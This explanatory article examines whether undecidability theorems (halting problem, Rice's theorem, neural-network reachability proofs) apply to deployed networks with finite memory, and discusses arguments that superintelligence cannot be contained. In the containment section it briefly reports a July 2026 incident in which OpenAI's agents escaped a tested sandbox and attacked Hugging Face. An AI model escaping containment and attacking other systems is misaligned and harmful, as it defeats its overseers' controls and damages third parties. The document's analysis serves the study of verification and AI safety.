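# The finite-state objection to undecidability arguments about deployed neural networks

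## Background: what undecidability theorems say about neural networks

Logicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can answer certain kinds of question for every computer program, and since the early 1990s researchers have proved similar theorems about neural networks. Some writers on AI safety conclude that nobody can ever guarantee that an advanced AI system is safe. The finite-state objection is that these theorems describe idealised machines with unlimited memory, whereas the computers that run real networks have fixed memory and therefore only finitely many states to check. The strength of this objection depends on what the theorems assume about machines and how their proofs use those assumptions.

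### Automata, Turing machines and configurations

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed, finite set of states that moves from state to state as it reads input. For example, an automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", can track whether the number of 1s in its input is even or odd. It starts in "even", switches state when it reads a 1, and stays in the same state when it reads a 0. On the input 1011, it moves to odd, odd, even and odd, which is correct because the input contains three 1s. The machine's only memory is its current state. That is enough to tell odd from even, but no finite automaton can check, for inputs of every length, whether a block of 0s is followed by an equally long block of 1s. An automaton with 100 states must reach the same state after two different numbers of 0s between 0 and 100, so it gives both inputs the same answer when the same number of 1s follows.

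A Turing machine also has finitely many states, but it reads and writes symbols, one square at a time, on a tape of unlimited length. For each state and each symbol under the reading head, its program, a finite table, specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example with two states. In state $q_1$ the machine writes 0, moves right and enters $q_2$; in $q_2$ it writes 1, moves right and returns to $q_1$. Started on a blank tape, it prints 010101... forever.

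A machine's configuration is its memory contents and its place in the program, which together determine what it does next. For the even-odd automaton, this is the current state. For a Turing machine, it is the tape contents, the head position and the internal state. The printing machine starts in $q_1$ with a blank tape, then moves to $q_2$ with 0 on the tape, $q_1$ with 01, and $q_2$ with 010. It has only two states, but it never repeats a configuration because each step adds a symbol to the tape.

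At any given moment a Turing machine has written on finitely many squares of its tape, and the idealisation is only that this number has no maximum set in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the model assumes unlimited memory and time so that no function counts as uncomputable merely because some computer is too small or too slow. This makes negative results about Turing machines strong, because if a machine with unlimited tape and time cannot solve a problem, no computer that anyone builds will solve it either.

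### Decidability, the halting problem and Rice's theorem

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if one algorithm correctly answers every question in the class after finitely many steps. Any single question is trivially decidable. For example, either "print yes" or "print no" correctly answers whether a particular program ever stops, even if nobody knows which. Any finite list of questions is also decidable, because the algorithm can be a table of answers. The safety of one particular system therefore cannot be undecidable in this sense. Only an infinite class of systems, or of inputs to a system, can give rise to an undecidable problem.

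The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose an algorithm H always did this correctly. Someone could then write a program G that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. G then does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When G is run on its own text, H's output about G is wrong in both cases, so no such algorithm exists. Alan Turing proved an equivalent result in 1936, about whether a machine ever prints a given symbol.

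Turing's theorem rules out a tool that can determine whether any given program halts. If a program does halt, anyone can confirm it by running the program until it stops. Verification tools can also prove whether many individual programs halt. The International Competition on Software Verification has a category for termination, and *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) used the category's 2025 edition to compare language models with its three leading tools.

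This theorem idealises both the would-be algorithm H and the programs it must judge, giving them unlimited memory and time. Idealising H strengthens the impossibility result, but idealising the programs makes H's task harder than judging programs on real computers.

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in the early 1950s. By Rice's theorem, any property of the function a program computes is undecidable if some programs have the property and others lack it. The proof starts with a program Q that has the property and assumes that a program that never produces any output lacks it (if not, the proof uses the opposite property). For any program M, one can write a new program that first runs M and then behaves like Q. If M stops, the new program computes the same function as Q and so has the property. If M never stops, the new program never outputs anything and so lacks the property. An algorithm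 for the property would therefore decide halting. Nearly all later undecidability proofs use this kind of argument, called a reduction.

Rice's theorem applies only to properties of a program's input-output behaviour. "Returns 0 on every input" is such a property, and it is undecidable. "Contains an if-statement" concerns the program's text, and searching the text settles it. "Takes more than 100 steps on the input 7" concerns how the program runs, because two programs can compute the same function at different speeds, and running the program for 100 steps settles it.

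### Safety as a reachability question

In the verification literature, a safety property is a requirement that some bad thing never happens. A finite part of a run, ending when the bad thing occurs, is enough to refute it. Checking safety is a reachability question, which asks whether a system can ever enter a given set of states. The system is safe if it can't reach the unsafe ones. A verifier is an algorithm that takes a system and a property and returns whether the system has the property. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, follow standard usage in calling a verifier sound if its answers are always correct and complete if it always terminates. When a verification problem is undecidable, no verifier for it is both sound and complete, but a sound verifier that sometimes runs forever is still possible.

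Requirements for neural networks vary. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of an image classifier whose output should not change entirely when the image changes slightly. For a network that controls a machine, a typical requirement is that whenever some quantity reaches a critical threshold, it soon falls back below that threshold.

The image example involves a feed-forward network, in which numbers pass once through a fixed series of layers. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies an activation function, most simply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(x,0)$. Questions of this kind are decidable for one pass through a ReLU network, even over exact real numbers. Isac and colleagues proved that for a set of other activation functions, including the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, decidability is equivalent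 to a problem about the exponential function that Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s and that was still open when they wrote.

Undecidability arises when a network runs repeatedly and carries numbers over from one step to the next. Recurrent networks do this by design, and Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network that classifies strings, whether the network accepts any string. A feed-forward network also carries numbers over when it runs in a control loop, where its output changes the state of the world and the new state becomes its next input.

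### A network that runs a counter machine

Schilling and Zimmermann's *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* studies a loop in which a controller, a feed-forward ReLU network, reads the state of a physical system, the plant, and issues a command. The plant then moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. Earlier work had shown that reachability is undecidable for sufficiently complicated plants even without a controller. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that with a neural-network controller, it remains undecidable even for simple plants.

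The proof uses a two-counter machine, a device with a short program and two counters that hold whole numbers of any size. INC(i) adds one to counter i, and DEC(i) subtracts one unless the counter is zero. JZ(i, n) jumps to line n if counter i is zero and otherwise continues to the next line. STOP ends the run. The following program counts up to two and back down.

| Line | Instruction |
|---|---|
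| 0 | INC(0) |
| 1 | INC(0) |
| 2 | JZ(0, 5) |
| 3 | DEC(0) |
| 4 | JZ(1, 2) |
| 5 | STOP |

A configuration consists of the line number and the two counter values. The run starts at (0, 0, 0), continues through (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 0), (3, 2, 0), (4, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0), and stops at (5, 0, 0) after nine steps. Counter 1 stays at zero, so line 4 always jumps back to line 2. If line 3 were INC(0) instead, counter 0 would grow forever.

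Despite their simplicity, these machines can store the contents of an entire tape as one large number, because their counters have no maximum. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that the halting problem for these machines is undecidable.

Schilling and Zimmermann build, for any such program, a network with three inputs and three outputs. The inputs are the line number $pc$ and the counters $c_0$ and $c_1$, and the outputs are the same three values one step later. The network first needs to know which line is active. For each line $\ell$ a few neurons compute a signal $a_\ell$ that equals 1 if $pc=\ell$ and 0 otherwise. With $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(pc-\ell+1)$, the formula

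$$a_\ell=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)\big)$$

does this for whole numbers: $z=1$ gives 1, while $z=0$, $z=2$ and all larger values give 0.

Each instruction then gets its own small block of neurons, which changes the configuration if its line is active and passes it on unchanged if not. For INC(0) on line $\ell$, the block adds $a_\ell$ to both $c_0$ and $pc$. For DEC(0), it adds $a_\ell$ to $pc$ and replaces $c_0$ by $\mathrm{ReLU}(c_0-a_\ell)$, so the counter cannot fall below zero. For a conditional jump, the block computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_\ell-c_0)$, which equals 1 exactly when line $\ell$ is active and the counter is zero, and uses it to add the right jump distance to $pc$.

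All blocks work in parallel, and the last layer adds their outputs. A program with $k$ lines has $k-1$ blocks, one for every line except STOP. At most one block changes the configuration, so the sum contains $k-2$ extra copies of the old configuration, which the last layer subtracts. In the example, if the configuration is (3, 2, 0), the block for line 3 outputs (4, 1, 0) and the other four output (3, 2, 0), which add up to (16, 9, 0). Subtracting four copies of (3, 2, 0) leaves (4, 1, 0), the correct next configuration. At the STOP line every block passes its input through, so the network returns the configuration unchanged.

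The plant only makes the network's output the new state. The system starts at (0, 0, 0), and the target set contains all states in which $pc$ is the number of the STOP line. The control loop reaches the target if and only if the counter machine halts. A verifier that always answered the reachability question correctly would solve the halting problem for two-counter machines, so no such verifier exists.

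The networks in this proof have integer weights, and six hidden layers are enough for every counter machine. A variant needs only one hidden layer, but its network is much wider and has more inputs and outputs. The undecidability therefore does not depend on depth or unusual weights. As with halting, if the loop reaches the target from a given starting state, running it will eventually show this. Schilling and Zimmermann extend this result to regions of starting states for a class of plants that can model such systems as adaptive cruise control. Their procedure eventually finds every reachable bad state, but may run forever when the system is safe.

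Particular networks in this undecidable class can still have short safety proofs. One example is the modified program with INC(0) on line 3, where the bad state is the STOP line, line 5. After the first two steps, the machine is on line 2, 3 or 4, the first counter is at least 2 and the second is 0. Each further step preserves these facts, and they exclude line 5, so this short argument covers an infinite run. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, describe this as the usual form of a safety proof. It rests on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, is preserved by every step and rules out a violation.

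### From programs to superintelligence

The best-known use of these ideas in AI safety is by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They ask whether a control program could reliably prevent harm from a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. Such a program would have to decide, for any program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm humans. To show that this is impossible, they take any Turing machine T with input I and construct a program that runs T on I and then does something harmful. Running T does no harm by itself, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. The new program therefore does harm exactly when T halts, so an algorithm that could always detect harm could also solve the halting problem.

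So far this is a theorem about arbitrary programs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the agent's program can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine from a description of it, and that the agent's possible inputs include everything such a machine can run. They conclude that no single algorithm solves every instance of the containment problem, though they allow for approximate methods with a small rate of error. Their main proof does not depend on Rice's theorem, but they also cite it and give "harm humans" as an example of a property it covers, although harm may depend on what a program does while it runs rather than on the function it computes. Kang and Kim avoid this difficulty by reducing directly from the halting problem to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted programs. Their reduction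 assumes that at least one unsafe program exists and that running a harmless computation first neither causes a violation nor prevents a later one.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, disputes the conclusion. CSER argues that engineers need to verify only the particular programs they write, not arbitrary ones, and can write them in ways that make verification easier. This is right about the theorem on arbitrary programs, but it does not by itself answer the added assumption that one fixed agent can run any program it receives. Under that assumption, "will it do harm on this input?" is a separate question for each of infinitely many inputs, and that class of questions is undecidable. CSER also answers that designers could build a highly capable AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. The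 disagreement is then about which systems people will build, which computability theory cannot settle.

Researchers still make such arguments. Melo and co-authors have made one about whether an AI system is aligned with human intentions. Kang and Kim argue that no finite number of passed tests establishes that a program has no exploit. They apply this argument to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left a sandbox, which OpenAI had tested, and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

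### Memory, precision and time

All these proofs assume unlimited memory. The Turing machine can always use another square of tape, and the counter machine can always add one to a counter. The argument about superintelligence makes the same assumption, since an agent that simulates every Turing machine needs room for whatever those machines write.

In the neural-network proofs, unlimited memory takes the form of unlimited numerical precision. Schilling and Zimmermann's network has a fixed number of neurons and no tape, and it carries only three numbers from one step to the next. These numbers must be free to grow without bound, and the arithmetic on them must be exact, because an error of one unit in $pc$ would send the simulated machine to the wrong line. Bollig's proof for recurrent networks keeps the numbers between 0 and 1 but needs ever finer fractions. The network tracks probabilities,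 and the product of $n$ probabilities of 1/3 has the denominator $3^n$. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag's earlier simulation of Turing machines by recurrent networks also stores a stack of symbols in the digits of a number.

Finally, the proofs set no limit on running time. Whether a program violates a specification on a given input within a million steps is decidable, because one can run the program for a million steps and check. The same holds for a control loop with a given starting state and a fixed number of cycles. The undecidable question is whether a violation ever occurs.

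## The objection, premise by premise

The finite-state objection concerns a deployed system, meaning a network with its weights, the software that feeds it inputs, and the computer that runs both. The argument has five steps.

1. The deployed system holds at most $B$ bits.
2. Its next configuration depends only on its present configuration and on input from a finite alphabet.
3. So it is a finite automaton with at most $2^B$ states.
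4. Reachability and halting are decidable for finite automata.
5. So the undecidability theorems do not apply to it.

In step 1, $B$ counts every bit that the system can change while it runs, including the neurons' outputs, the text processed so far, the surrounding program's variables and anything that program has saved to disk. Fixed weights are not counted, because a bit that never changes cannot distinguish one configuration from another. Each of the $B$ bits has two possible values, so the system has at most $2^B$ configurations.

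Step 2 describes an idealised digital machine. *The Abstract Machines of Computation Theory* (Shores, 2009) summarises Marvin Minsky's textbook account, in which the machine changes state only at separate moments and its output depends on earlier input, not on input arriving at the same moment. The outside world affects the machine only through a sequence of input symbols, such as typed characters or rounded sensor readings.

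*Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) divides a language model system into three parts. A transformer with fixed weights, precision and context window turns the tokens in its window into probabilities for the next token. A decoding rule picks one token, and a context manager selects what goes into the window next. The paper shows that if the manager keeps replacing old text with a short summary, the whole system has only a constant amount of working memory, as step 3 requires.

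### The repeated configuration

Step 4 holds because a deterministic machine that receives no input and has at most $2^B$ possible configurations must repeat one if it runs for $2^B$ steps without halting. By then it has passed through $2^B+1$ configurations, counting the one it started in, so at least two must be the same. Because the machine is deterministic, it does the same thing after each visit to the repeated configuration, so it loops forever. Running the machine for $2^B$ steps therefore decides whether it ever halts. The same run settles reachability, because a configuration that has not appeared by then never will.

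A recurrent network with two units shows how this works. The units $a$ and $b$ each hold a whole number from 0 to 3, and at every step

$$a' = 3-b, \qquad b' = a.$$

Each unit needs two bits, so $B=4$ and the network has 16 states. Suppose that (1,1) is unsafe. From (0,0) the network moves to (3,0), (3,3), (0,3) and back to (0,0). It will repeat these four states forever, so it never reaches (1,1). Simulating four steps is therefore enough to prove that this infinite run is safe, without checking the other 12 states.

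With inputs, each state can have several successors, so checking one run is no longer enough. The check must instead search a finite graph, with an arrow from each state to every state that some input symbol can lead to. Suppose the network also reads a 0 or a 1 at each step. On 0 it behaves as before, and on 1 it lowers $a$ by one, unless $a$ is already 0, and leaves $b$ unchanged. A search from (0,0) finds 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3 new states in its first five steps, and reaches the last of the 16 states, (1,1), at the sixth. The input 010100 leads there through (3,0), (2,0), (3,2), (2,2) and (1,2). The network was safe without inputs, but the search shows, after following only 32 arrows, that it is unsafe when someone else chooses them.

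Michael Rabin and Dana Scott proved the general result in 1959. Their paper, *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, shows how to decide whether an automaton answers "no" to every input. There are infinitely many inputs, but it is enough to test those shorter than the number of states. If the shortest accepted input were at least that long, the automaton would pass through some state twice while reading it. Cutting out the symbols between the two visits would leave a shorter accepted input, which is a contradiction.

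They also proved that two automata behave identically on every input if they agree on all inputs shorter than the product of their numbers of states. A finite test can therefore show, in principle, that an updated system behaves exactly like the old one. This fails without the limit on memory. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) studies controllers that read and write on an unbounded grid, and proves that no algorithm can compute, for every pair of them, an input length up to which testing is enough to show that the two behave identically.

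Step 4 is the claim that one procedure works for all finite automata. A claim about only one system would be worth little, since any single question is trivially decidable. Given any system's software, weights and memory size, the procedure can compute the successors of every configuration and search the resulting graph, though this may be infeasible in practice.

Step 4 also bears on the assumption by Alfonseca and colleagues that a superintelligence can run any program it receives. An agent with $B$ bits cannot, because it has no room for most programs or for what they write. One can find out whether it does harm on a given input by feeding it the input and then watching for at most $2^B$ further steps.

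### A finite machine is a different machine

The objection in step 5 is that the theorems are about other machines, not that they are false. This difference can change the answer to a safety question. For example, the two-counter program with INC(0) on line 3 provably never stops on an ideal machine, where its first counter grows forever.

If each counter has only two bits, it can hold at most 3. If a full counter stays at 3, the machine is in configuration (4, 3, 0) after four steps and again after seven, which proves that it runs forever. If the counter instead wraps round from 3 to 0, as fixed-size integers do in many programming languages, it is eventually zero when line 2 tests it, and the machine jumps to STOP after nine steps in all. Whether the machine halts is easy to decide in both cases. But if STOP is the unsafe state, the machine that wraps round is unsafe, although the unbounded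 one was provably safe. A proof about the unbounded model carries over to the real machine only if that machine never reaches the limits that the model leaves out.

### Randomness

Language models usually pick tokens at random, but in most software this is consistent with step 2 because the random numbers come from a pseudorandom generator. The generator computes them by a fixed rule from a starting value, the seed, so its internal state is part of the configuration and counts towards $B$. Cui and colleagues accordingly treat sampling with a fixed seed as deterministic.

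True randomness, such as numbers drawn from electronic noise, gives each configuration several possible successors, each with a probability. If no further input arrives, the result is a Markov chain, a process in which the present state alone fixes the probabilities of the next one. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes language models this way. Its smallest example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three tokens. The states are the strings of length one, two and three, so there are $2+4+8=14$. From 01 the model moves to 010 or 011. Once the window is full, the model drops the oldest token, so 011 leads to 110 or 111. Zekri and colleagues trained a small network with this vocabulary and window and wrote out all its transition probabilities in a 14-by-14 table.

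The same graph search decides whether such a chain can ever reach a given state, with an arrow wherever the probability is above zero. For language models, though, the answer may not be very informative. The usual final layer, a softmax, gives every token some positive probability, so with exact arithmetic and no filtering of unlikely tokens, the model can produce any text. It is more useful to ask how likely the model is to produce something harmful. Without further input, that is decidable too, provided the transition probabilities are fractions, because solving a finite set of linear equations gives the probability of ever reaching a state.

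Combining true randomness with unlimited input can make questions about a finite-state machine undecidable. A probabilistic finite automaton has finitely many states, reads input symbols one by one and chooses its moves at random. The emptiness problem is to decide whether any input makes it accept with a probability above a given threshold, and this problem is undecidable. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) traces three proofs, by Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda in 1969, by Volker Claus, and by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton in 1989. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2024) shows that the problem remains undecidable for a single automaton when only the starting probabilities vary.

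The finite number of states does not help here because the probabilities can take infinitely many values. Consider a machine with the states "quiet" and "alarm" that moves from quiet to alarm with probability 1/2 whenever it reads a symbol. After $n$ symbols, the probability that it is still quiet is $1/2^n$. The machine stores one bit, but the exact probability depends on the length of the input, which has no limit.

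For a truly random system, then, step 4 covers whether any input can lead to harm, but not whether any input can make the probability of harm greater than a threshold such as one in a thousand. This is a narrow exception to the objection. It disappears if the system uses pseudorandom numbers instead or if inputs have a maximum length, because then there are only finitely many cases to check.

### Who has made the argument

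The idea that a neural network is a finite automaton is older than the theorems that treat networks as Turing machines. Rabin and Scott name Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 "nerve-nets" as one of the first definitions of finite automata. Each neuron in such a net either fires or does not, so a net of $k$ neurons has at most $2^k$ states. Minsky later proved the converse, that every finite-state machine can be simulated by some neural net. The textbook chapter *Minsky's neural automata* presents this theorem as crucial to the field.

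Rabin and Scott also gave an early version of the objection. They reported a growing feeling among researchers that the Turing machine was "too general to serve as an accurate model of actual computers". Their reason was step 1, that even for simple calculations nobody can say in advance how much tape a Turing machine will need. They added that an existing machine may have billions of internal states, but the theory requires only that the number be finite. A billion states take only 30 bits of memory, which is less than four bytes.

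In his 1967 textbook, *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, Minsky stated the repeated-configuration argument in general form. Any finite-state machine left to itself eventually falls into a periodic pattern, whose length cannot exceed the number of its states. He immediately added that he suspected arguments based on finiteness alone might have little significance, because the pattern can be so long. A machine with a million two-state parts stores only 125 kilobytes, about the size of a small image file, but it has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ states, a number with about 300,000 digits. Even running at the frequency of cosmic rays, it might need vastly longer than the history of the galaxy to complete one cycle.

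The computer scientist Victor Yodaiken gave one of the most forceful modern versions in 2019, in the form of three theses:

- A problem can be decidable and still be infeasible for any physical computer.
- A problem can be undecidable and still be one that computers solve in practice.
- Programs on physical computers have finitely many states, so a Turing machine can trivially decide whether they halt and whether they are correct.

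The first two theses limit what the third implies. Yodaiken claims that undecidability gives no information about how hard verification is, not that verification is easy. He rejects the common answer that a huge number of states is practically the same as infinitely many. He also rejects the suggestion that a computer has unlimited memory because its owner can keep swapping disks, arguing that this describes a different system that includes an immortal owner, infinite matter and unlimited time.

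In *Rant*, Arnould (2011) used the repeated-configuration proof against popular claims that mathematics rules out a perfect virus scanner or a program that finds every bug in other programs. He conceded that the number of configurations is huge, but noted that worst-case results about that number do not determine how long a scanner would need for one particular file.

The mathematician Doron Zeilberger goes further and rejects infinity altogether. In *Opinion 125*, Zeilberger (2012) called the notion of a Turing machine flawed because it assumes an infinite tape. He wrote that a proper machine has "memory up to M" and that the proper question is whether it halts in fewer than $N$ steps. He considers the unrestricted halting problem meaningless.

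The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson replied with an example that Zeilberger (2016) reprints in *Opinion 155*. Suppose a machine lists every proof from ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. The statement that it never halts is a testable prediction about a program, so it is meaningful, even though ZF cannot prove it if ZF is consistent. Zeilberger answered that statements about infinitely many numbers have meaning only once someone has proved them in symbolic form. Aaronson's argument is stronger, but the finite-state objection does not depend on Zeilberger being right. One can accept that the halting problem is meaningful and still deny that it describes a laptop. A laptop running Aaronson's program would find a contradiction, run out of memory or repeat a configuration, and which of these happens is decidable.

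The argument also appears on the forum LessWrong, where the pseudonymous author Morpheus made it in *Coping with Undecidability* (2022). The discussion below the post used the game of life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A board with $n$ cells has $2^n$ states, so its history must eventually repeat. Morpheus added that a computer predicting this history would need an even bigger board, and that no bigger board exists for the universe as a whole. Morpheus later found the unbounded model useful after seeing impossibility proofs that show a proposed method would decide an undecidable problem.

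In the latest version, Kang and Kim state the objection in order to answer it. They accept that a machine with $n$ bits has at most $2^n$ states and that Turing's theorem, strictly speaking, does not apply to it. Checking every reachable state would prove safety rather than merely test for it, because the checker would know the list was complete. But no defender can complete such a list for a machine with billions of bits. Untested states always remain, just as they would if there were infinitely many, so Kang and Kim conclude that only a proof that avoids checking states one by one can establish safety. That is a claim about how much computation is needed, and it does not refute steps 1 to 5.

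### Memory, precision and steps

People who make the objection often confuse three limits. The five steps above assume a limit on total memory. Another version relies on limited precision. Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, say 16, so a network cannot encode an unlimited tape in the digits of a number. In a recurrent network, this also limits total memory, because the number of units and the number of bits per unit are both fixed.

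Limited precision alone does not make a transformer a finite-state machine, because the text it reads also serves as memory. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a transformer whose size and precision stay the same for all input lengths can simulate any Turing machine if its context window may grow. The window length it needs is proportional to the length of tape the Turing machine uses. The objection therefore requires the window and any other storage to be fixed, as well as the precision.

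The third version limits the number of steps to some $N$, which makes the question decidable even for a Turing machine with unlimited tape. This holds for all inputs at once, because the machine can read only finitely many symbols in $N$ steps. Yodaiken uses this version when he points out that it is decidable whether a Turing machine halts within the lifetime of the Milky Way. Zeilberger's reformulation limits both memory and steps.

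A limit on steps requires no assumption about memory, but it changes the question from whether a violation ever occurs to whether one occurs within $N$ steps. A violation could still occur at the next step. A limit on memory preserves the original question, because an undisturbed run reaches no new states after $2^B$ steps. In the toy network without inputs, after three steps from (0,0) we know only that (1,1) has not occurred yet, but after the fourth we know that it never will.

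### Where the replies attack

Critics who deny step 1 point to storage outside the network. *Differentiable Exact Learning* accepts that a finite-precision neural controller is a finite machine, though a prohibitively large one, and attributes undecidability to the unbounded grid. Cui and colleagues note that a context manager that can run arbitrary programs makes the whole system Turing complete, whatever the transformer does.

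Step 2 fails for systems with true randomness. It also assumes that a machine cannot go back and reread its input. Rabin and Scott found that a finite automaton gains no power from moving back and forth on one input tape. With two such tapes, however, no algorithm can decide whether a given automaton accepts any input, even though the automaton has finitely many internal states. Its configuration also includes the positions of its reading heads, and the number of possible positions grows without limit as the tapes get longer. Physical noise also violates step 2, but it may help the objection, because some undecidability proofs depend on exact numbers that noise would destroy.

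Step 4 is still true despite Minsky's warning and Kang and Kim's reply, but both give reasons to doubt its practical value. Yodaiken's third thesis is that a Turing machine, which has unlimited memory, can decide the questions. Morpheus's remark about the bigger board raises a related criticism, which is how much of that thesis remains if the verifier is also a finite machine.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) disputes the move to step 5 in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He calls the finite approach "Universal Finite Verification" and attributes it to Melo and co-authors, who propose restricting advanced AI to finite systems that always halt. He grants that the safety of one finite system is decidable. But a system that rewrites itself may turn into other finite systems, so he demands a guarantee that covers all of them. He relies on Boris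 Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list exactly those statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. The objection stated above concerns one system with a fixed $B$, so his reply applies only if safety requires a guarantee for systems of every size.

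## How many states a deployed system has, and where the system ends

According to step 1 of the finite-state objection, everything a deployed system can change while it runs fits in $B$ bits. For a network on its own, anyone can compute $B$ from the design. But most deployed networks run with other software that chooses what they read, stores what they write and sometimes runs programs for them. The value of $B$, and whether the design fixes it at all, therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

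### Counting the states of a network

A recurrent network carries a fixed-length list of numbers, its hidden values, from one step to the next. With $D$ hidden values of $k$ bits each, it stores $kD$ bits and has at most $2^{kD}$ states. A network with 1,000 hidden values of 16 bits each stores 16,000 bits, as much as a text file of 2,000 characters, and has at most about $10^{4816}$ states.

Many of these states never occur. If the activation function is the hyperbolic tangent, every hidden value lies between −1 and 1. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, only 30,722 of the 65,536 bit patterns represent numbers in that range, which lowers the bound to about $10^{4487}$. The bound is much lower for short inputs. A network that starts in a fixed state and reads a 0 or a 1 at each step can reach at most $2^{t+1}-1$ states in its first $t$ steps, or about $2.5\times10^{30}$ in 100 steps.

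The state count applies only if the total number of bits per value is fixed, and "finite precision" does not always mean that. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024), which studies a family of recurrent networks, limits the number of bits after the binary point but allows any number before it. A hidden value that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on can take infinitely many values and still have finite precision in this sense. So can the whole-number counters in Schilling and Zimmermann's network.

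Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, a technique known as chain of thought. For a recurrent network whose values have a fixed number of bits, this adds no states, so the number of states remains finite, but it does make the network more powerful. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) proves that with chain of thought, such networks produce the same probability distributions over texts as finite automata that choose their moves at random. Without it, they match only those automata in which each text can arise in just one way. Hidden intermediate steps let several paths lead to the same visible text, so that their probabilities add up. To match Turing machines, Nowak and colleagues had to let the precision grow without limit.

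A transformer's memory is the text it reads. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a context window of $N$ tokens, there are $V^N$ possible full windows. If $V$ and $N$ are both 100,000, there are $10^{500{,}000}$ full windows, and partly filled windows add only about 0.001%. Storing one full window takes about 1.7 million bits, or 208 kilobytes.

The weights of a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights take up 200 gigabytes, about a million times as much space as the window. Fixed weights add no states; they only determine which state follows which. If a system keeps training while it runs, its weights change, and all 1.6 trillion bits count towards $B$.

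The software that runs a transformer also usually caches intermediate results for each token to avoid recomputing them, and this cache can fill gigabytes too. But if the software could recompute the cache from the window, two configurations with the same window have the same cache, so the cache adds no states either. A count based on the size of a computer's memory can therefore be much larger than the number of states the system has.

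The number of windows a transformer can reach is also often far below $V^N$. Suppose users can enter at most 1,000 tokens, and the model then picks every token deterministically until the window is full. There are about $10^{5000}$ possible prompts, and each leads to a single run of fewer than 100,000 windows. The system can therefore reach at most about $10^{5005}$ of the $10^{500{,}000}$ windows.

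### What the software keeps when the window is full

When a conversation or document is longer than the window, some rule must determine what the transformer reads. The fixed system of Cui and colleagues consists of a transformer, a decoding rule and a context manager, and the context manager supplies this rule. It stores a text that may be longer than the window and uses each new token to update it. The transformer and the decoding rule are finite by design, so any unlimited memory must be in the context manager.

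A manager that can run arbitrary programs already makes the whole system Turing complete, or able to compute whatever a Turing machine can, so Cui and colleagues concentrate on managers that can do only simple things to the stored text, such as removing tokens from the front or adding them at the end. Small differences between such managers turn out to matter a great deal:

| What the software does | Working memory for an input of $n$ tokens | Power of the whole system |
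|---|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary | Constant | At most a finite automaton |
| Moves along a queue, adding one token per step | Proportional to $n$ | A Turing machine with a tape of that length |
| Moves along a queue, sometimes adding two tokens | Unlimited | A Turing machine |
| Reads and writes external memory | Unlimited | A Turing machine |

Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex CLI have a command that summarises the text in the context window. In the version that Cui and colleagues analyse, the transformer writes a short summary when the window is almost full. The summary replaces the text in the window, and the system continues reading the input. They show that this takes only constant memory by describing a Turing machine that simulates the system. The machine reads the input once from front to back, keeps the current window in $N$ cells of its tape and uses a fixed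 number of further cells to compute the transformer's next token, so its memory use does not grow with the input. A machine with constant memory can recognise only regular languages, which are the sets of strings that finite automata recognise.

The limit holds however good the summaries are. Suppose such a system has a window of 100,000 tokens and has to check whether the second half of a document repeats the first half word for word. If the first half is longer than the window, there are more possible first halves than possible window contents. Two different first halves must then leave the same contents in the window, and the system treats them alike from that point on, so it will give the wrong answer for some documents.

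### How a queue replaces a tape

In an appending system, the stored text is a queue. The window covers the first $N$ tokens, the new token goes to the end, and the manager deletes the first token. The queue therefore always has the length $n$ of the original input. A Turing machine can imitate this with one cell for each token and a fixed workspace, so the system needs only space linear in $n$.

Cui and colleagues also prove the converse, that an appending system with a window of only two tokens can do anything a Turing machine can do in linear space. They show that for any table that assigns a token to each pair of tokens, some one-layer transformer reproduces the table exactly. They combine this with a result from Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), who showed in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that such tables are enough to simulate a tape with a queue.

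The head of a Turing machine can move both ways, while a queue moves only one way, so the system circulates the whole queue and marks the symbol where the head is. Suppose the queue is a b c\* d, where the star marks the head, and the head has to move one place to the left. At each step the system copies the first symbol to the end and puts a star on the copy only if the second symbol has one.

| Step | Window | Token added | Queue afterwards |
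|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b | a | b c\* d a |
| 2 | b c\* | b\* | c\* d a b\* |
| 3 | c\* d | c | d a b\* c |

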